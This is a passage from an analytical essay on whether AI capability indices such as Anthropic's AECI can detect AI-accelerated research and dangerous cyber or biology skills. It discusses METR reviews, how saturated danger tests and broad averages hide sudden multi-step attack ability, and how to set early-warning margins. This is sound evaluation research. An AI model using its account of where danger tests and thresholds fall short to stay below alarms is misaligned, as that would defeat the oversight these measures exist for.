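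A made-up example shows why the range is so wide. Five models set record scores of 130, 142, 147, 150 and 157 in months 0, 12, 18, 21 and 24. For simplicity, each line joins only the first and last models in its segment.

| Breakpoint | Slope ratio | If the newest model scored 3 points less | If it scored 3 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Month 18 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 2.29 |
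| Month 21 | 2.45 | 1.40 | 3.50 |

With the latest breakpoint, the second line depends on two models three months apart, so a small error in the newest score changes the ratio a lot. That score is also the least certain, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

Anthropic's error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too short. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than results from two independent sets would. For a simple average, the spread from this procedure is half the usual standard error. Refitting also can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

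Acceleration tests of this kind often raise false alarms, so Anthropic refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The card gives no figures for that check. Anthropic says the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

### Why Anthropic credited the bend to people

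Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons, and outsiders can check some of them much more fully than others.

| Anthropic's reason | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| People made the advances behind the gains, with little help from AI | Almost nothing, because the details are secret, though external reviewers received some of them |
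| The bend reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute | The logic, which is sound |
| Staff feel about four times as productive, but overall progress speeds up by less than a factor of 2 | The arithmetic, but not the estimates behind it |
| Early claims of major research contributions by the model shrank when Anthropic followed them up | Very little, because the card describes the cases only in general terms |

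The second reason also counts against using the slope ratio as a warning. If AI doubled the pace of research today, the ratio would rise only after several faster-than-usual releases.

The third reason depends on how much overall progress rises when researchers get more done. Experiments also need computing power, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. A simple model is

pace of progress = (researcher speed-up)^ε

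Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported, or about 40-fold. If the pace is proportional to the speed-up raised to the power ε, then 40^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.19. A fourfold speed-up therefore raises the pace by a factor of only 1.3.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress and gets a different estimate. Progress also comes from using more computing power, so Cotra reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double it. If researchers and experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times, which makes ε 0.30. By then, Anthropic's staff were informally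 reporting a roughly 12-fold speed-up. At that speed-up, the pace is 1.6 with Anthropic's April figure for ε and 2.1 with Cotra's, so the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The reported speed-ups are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the report. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which the slope ratio is meant to detect.

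Another approach uses output instead of opinions. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate. Even if it is right, doubling output would raise the pace of progress by only 14% to 23% with the two values of ε above.

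The bend may also have causes unrelated to who did the research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend for Anthropic's models would predict. If so, later models could fall back to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the jump.

### Later readings of the same series

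The next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were on the old trend. They set no records, so they did not affect the slope ratio. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5's value was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company did not count it as a record because the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Counting it would, if anything, have slightly flattened the later trend line, since Opus 5 gained less than a point on Mythos 5 in six weeks. Anthropic concluded that both models were above the old trend and that the pace had not increased again.

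According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

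METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that the ratio may be lower in that comparison because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

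METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

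Critics can still examine the published graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with other trend lines and found that a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the points quite well. If a trend line doesn't allow for a jump, the jump shows up as extra slope. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, plus a single jump of 6 points in the second year. It rises by 21 points that year, so the pace seems to have gone up by 40%, although the underlying pace is unchanged.

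Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also depends on the wording. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The test in the Opus 5 card is a sustained doubling attributable to AI, so 1.7 falls short. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that overall progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause, and concludes that the threshold has probably been crossed. Cotra also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, but Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

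METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The AECI gives good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they were in 2024 and most of 2025. It can't establish that the pace has doubled, because the ratio of 1.9 has a wide interval and assumes that a point means the same at every level of the scale. No index can show who or what caused a change of pace.

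### From a general score to a particular danger

A model's general score on the index can help judge a dangerous capability only if the score predicts how well the model does on tests of that capability, and those test results predict what someone could do with the model in the real world.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are a good test of the first step. They have almost the same AECI, and Anthropic rates them as comparable in AI research, but their cyber results differ.

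| Test | What counts as success | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding a flaw | 79.4% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Firefox 147 | At least partial progress | 87.2% | 90.0% | 0.28 |
| CyScenarioBench | Completing a multi-stage operation | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Complete success | 52.4% | 88.4% | 1.93 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at finding software flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at exploiting them. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Someone who knew only their AECI values would have expected Opus 5 to be at least as dangerous as Mythos 5.

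The individual gaps are less certain than they look. Anthropic used only nine challenges from CyScenarioBench. The Firefox test had 250 trials per model, but when Mythos Preview took it in April, almost all its successes relied on the same two bugs, so the trials were far from 250 independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran early versions of Opus 5 through three simulated network attacks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Two models can therefore be level on whole operations while one is clearly better at a particular stage, so cyber skill is not a single quantity either.

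The second step is harder to test. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, well above the experts' average of 0.22. Opus 5 also matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several other biology tests. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field, partly because of a trial in which each model had to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but a short test could not have revealed this problem.

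### Measuring what the general index leaves out

The part of a score that general capability doesn't explain is the residual:

residual = logit(actual score) − α × (C − D)

Suppose a cyber test has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, and two models both have an index value of 162. The equation predicts a logit of −0.3, or a score of 43%, for each. If one scores 47% and the other 34%, their residuals are about +0.2 and −0.4 logits.

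A single residual is mostly noise, since predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 logits near the middle of the scale. But a model that does better than predicted on many cyber tests probably has a specific strength in cyber. Averaging the residuals from four tests with independent errors reduces the typical error to 0.2 logits.

When residuals on several tests rise and fall together across models, they form a second dimension of capability. Burnham's "Claudiness" (strong coding, weak vision and mathematics) is one example. Two models with the same general index can be far apart on such a dimension, and they will then differ in any danger that depends on it.

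A second or third dimension may not measure danger, because the analysis can only find patterns in the tests it includes. If only one benchmark in forty tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, strength in that skill will look like noise on one test, however important the skill is. A dangerous skill can appear as its own dimension only if the index includes several tests of it.

### Danger tests saturate too

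In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of 40 security competition problems, in all ten trials of each. It also scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym as saturated.

Anthropic's tests of AI research skill have also become less useful. They were rule-out tests, meaning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research very much. In the published results, Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two tests: a compiler task, where it scored 81% against a threshold of 90%, and a forecasting task, where its error was slightly too large. Passing such a test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but once most models pass, the test no longer provides reassurance.

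Harder versions of a task can restore some of the information. In one task, the model has to make a training program run faster, and Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work. Opus 5 achieved a 69-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 a 70-fold one. When Anthropic started both models from code that was already optimised, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one, a difference that the easier version had not shown.

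When a model saturates a benchmark, testers learn only the minimum it can do. METR's 38 hard tasks set a lower bound on Mythos 5's abilities, but METR could not set an upper bound without writing more tasks. Anthropic now bases its decisions mainly on its daily use of each model and on its judgement that none is close to replacing its senior researchers. That may be the best evidence available, but it does not give a numerical measurement and outsiders cannot reproduce it.

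### What an index for one danger would need

A cyber or biology index could track a danger more closely than a general index. Epoch AI's method for fitting its mathematics and software indices would work, provided that the cyber or biology tests were linked to the general scale. Getting comparable scores is harder than fitting the index.

An index links two tests through models that took both. Anthropic's April card has CyberGym scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the July card has CyScenarioBench scores for Opus 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. No model is on both lists, so these scores can't link the two tests. The Firefox test is in both cards and could provide a link, but a weak one because it relies on a few bugs. Running two or three older models on each new test of dangerous capabilities would solve the problem. The developer has to do this because outsiders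 usually can't switch the safeguards off.

Safeguards can lower a model's score because a refusal looks like a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A low score for Fable on a cyber test could reflect those safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The capability index should therefore use results with safeguards off. A second series with safeguards on would be useful for judging the released product, but mixing the two would make a model with better safeguards look less capable.

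Testers also have to give each model the same effort. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expected higher limits to improve the results. On ExploitBench, another cyber test, Opus 5 averaged 9.6 out of 16 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt and 10.1 when the software told it to keep trying after it had stopped early. Attackers choose their own budgets, so the builder should report how scores change with effort.

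The builder also has to decide how to combine scores from different stages of an attack. Suppose an attack needs a model to find a flaw and then exploit it. Model P finds the flaw 90% of the time and exploits it 10% of the time, while model Q succeeds at each stage 50% of the time. A plain average would rate them equally dangerous, at 50%, but if the stages are independent, P completes the attack 9% of the time and Q 25%. It is better to publish the stage scores separately, along with results on complete operations.

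Comparisons with people help evaluators judge what a model's score implies about potential harm. For one biology test, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had results from 57 skilled people, which gave a human range for comparison. But even a person's score is weak evidence of whether they could carry out a whole project, and UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. A score on a danger index is therefore a reason to investigate a model, and evaluators still have to test the longer, messier work that real harm would involve.

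### How a sudden skill can hide behind a smooth average

A task with many steps can go from nearly impossible to routine while the average score rises only modestly. This can happen when an operation has 23 steps, a model is equally likely to succeed at each, and one failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Logit | Chance of completing all 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.6% |
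| 90% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 79% |

Between the first row and the third, the average score per step rises by 15 percentage points, and the chance of completing the operation rises about fiftyfold. If the steps have a slope of 0.21, as ARC-AGI does, this change requires a rise of a little over 7 ECI points, which takes about six months at 14 points a year.

One of UK AISI's simulated attacks had 23 steps. The best attempt by Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview reached. Counting steps gives that attempt 96%, while counting completed attacks gives it zero. Neither score shows how close the model is to finishing. Steps are not equally hard, and if the last one is much harder than the others, a model could stay at step 22 for a long time.

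A model can be dangerous even if it fails most attempts, because an attacker who can fail without being caught may need only one success. A model with a 9% chance of completing an operation has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries. Training aimed at one skill, or a better harness, can also sharply improve a dangerous capability while barely changing the general index.

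For these reasons, an alarm should go off well below the level at which a danger is expected. In an invented case, experts expect a dangerous skill to appear at an index value of 175, and developers need six months to prepare safeguards. The margin has three parts:

- **Preparation time.** At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points.
- **The jump between releases.** A new model may be well above the previous one before anyone tests it. GPT-6 Astra's 169 was 6.5 points above Fable 5's 162.5.
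- **Measurement error.** If the index value has a standard error of 2.5 points and the link from general capability to the skill has one of 5, the combined error is √(2.5² + 5²) = 5.6. Allowing 1.64 times that, for 95% confidence on one side, adds 9 points.

The total is about 23 points, so the alarm should go off at 152, which at the current pace is about 20 months before the expected date. If progress has doubled in speed, the preparation part grows to 14 points and the alarm moves down to 145. Most models that set off such an early alarm would not have the skill, so developers would soon learn to ignore it. A limit on any other general measure, including perplexity, has the same weakness.

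Better testing can halve the margin. If direct tests of the skill cut the second error from 5 points to 2, the allowance for error falls from 9 points to 5. Testing unfinished versions during training, as Anthropic does, removes most of the jump between releases. Together, these changes leave a margin of about 12 points, or roughly ten months of progress at 14 points a year.

The general index is more useful for deciding when to run those tests. A developer could commit to running a full set of danger tests whenever a new model scores 5 points above the last model that was fully tested. Skipping tests because the general level has not risen is riskier. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. The biology results gave some support for that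 choice, but Opus 5 got further than any earlier model on UK AISI's 23-step attack. Developers should therefore also run the full tests when new training targets a dangerous skill or a new harness improves it, even if the index has not risen.
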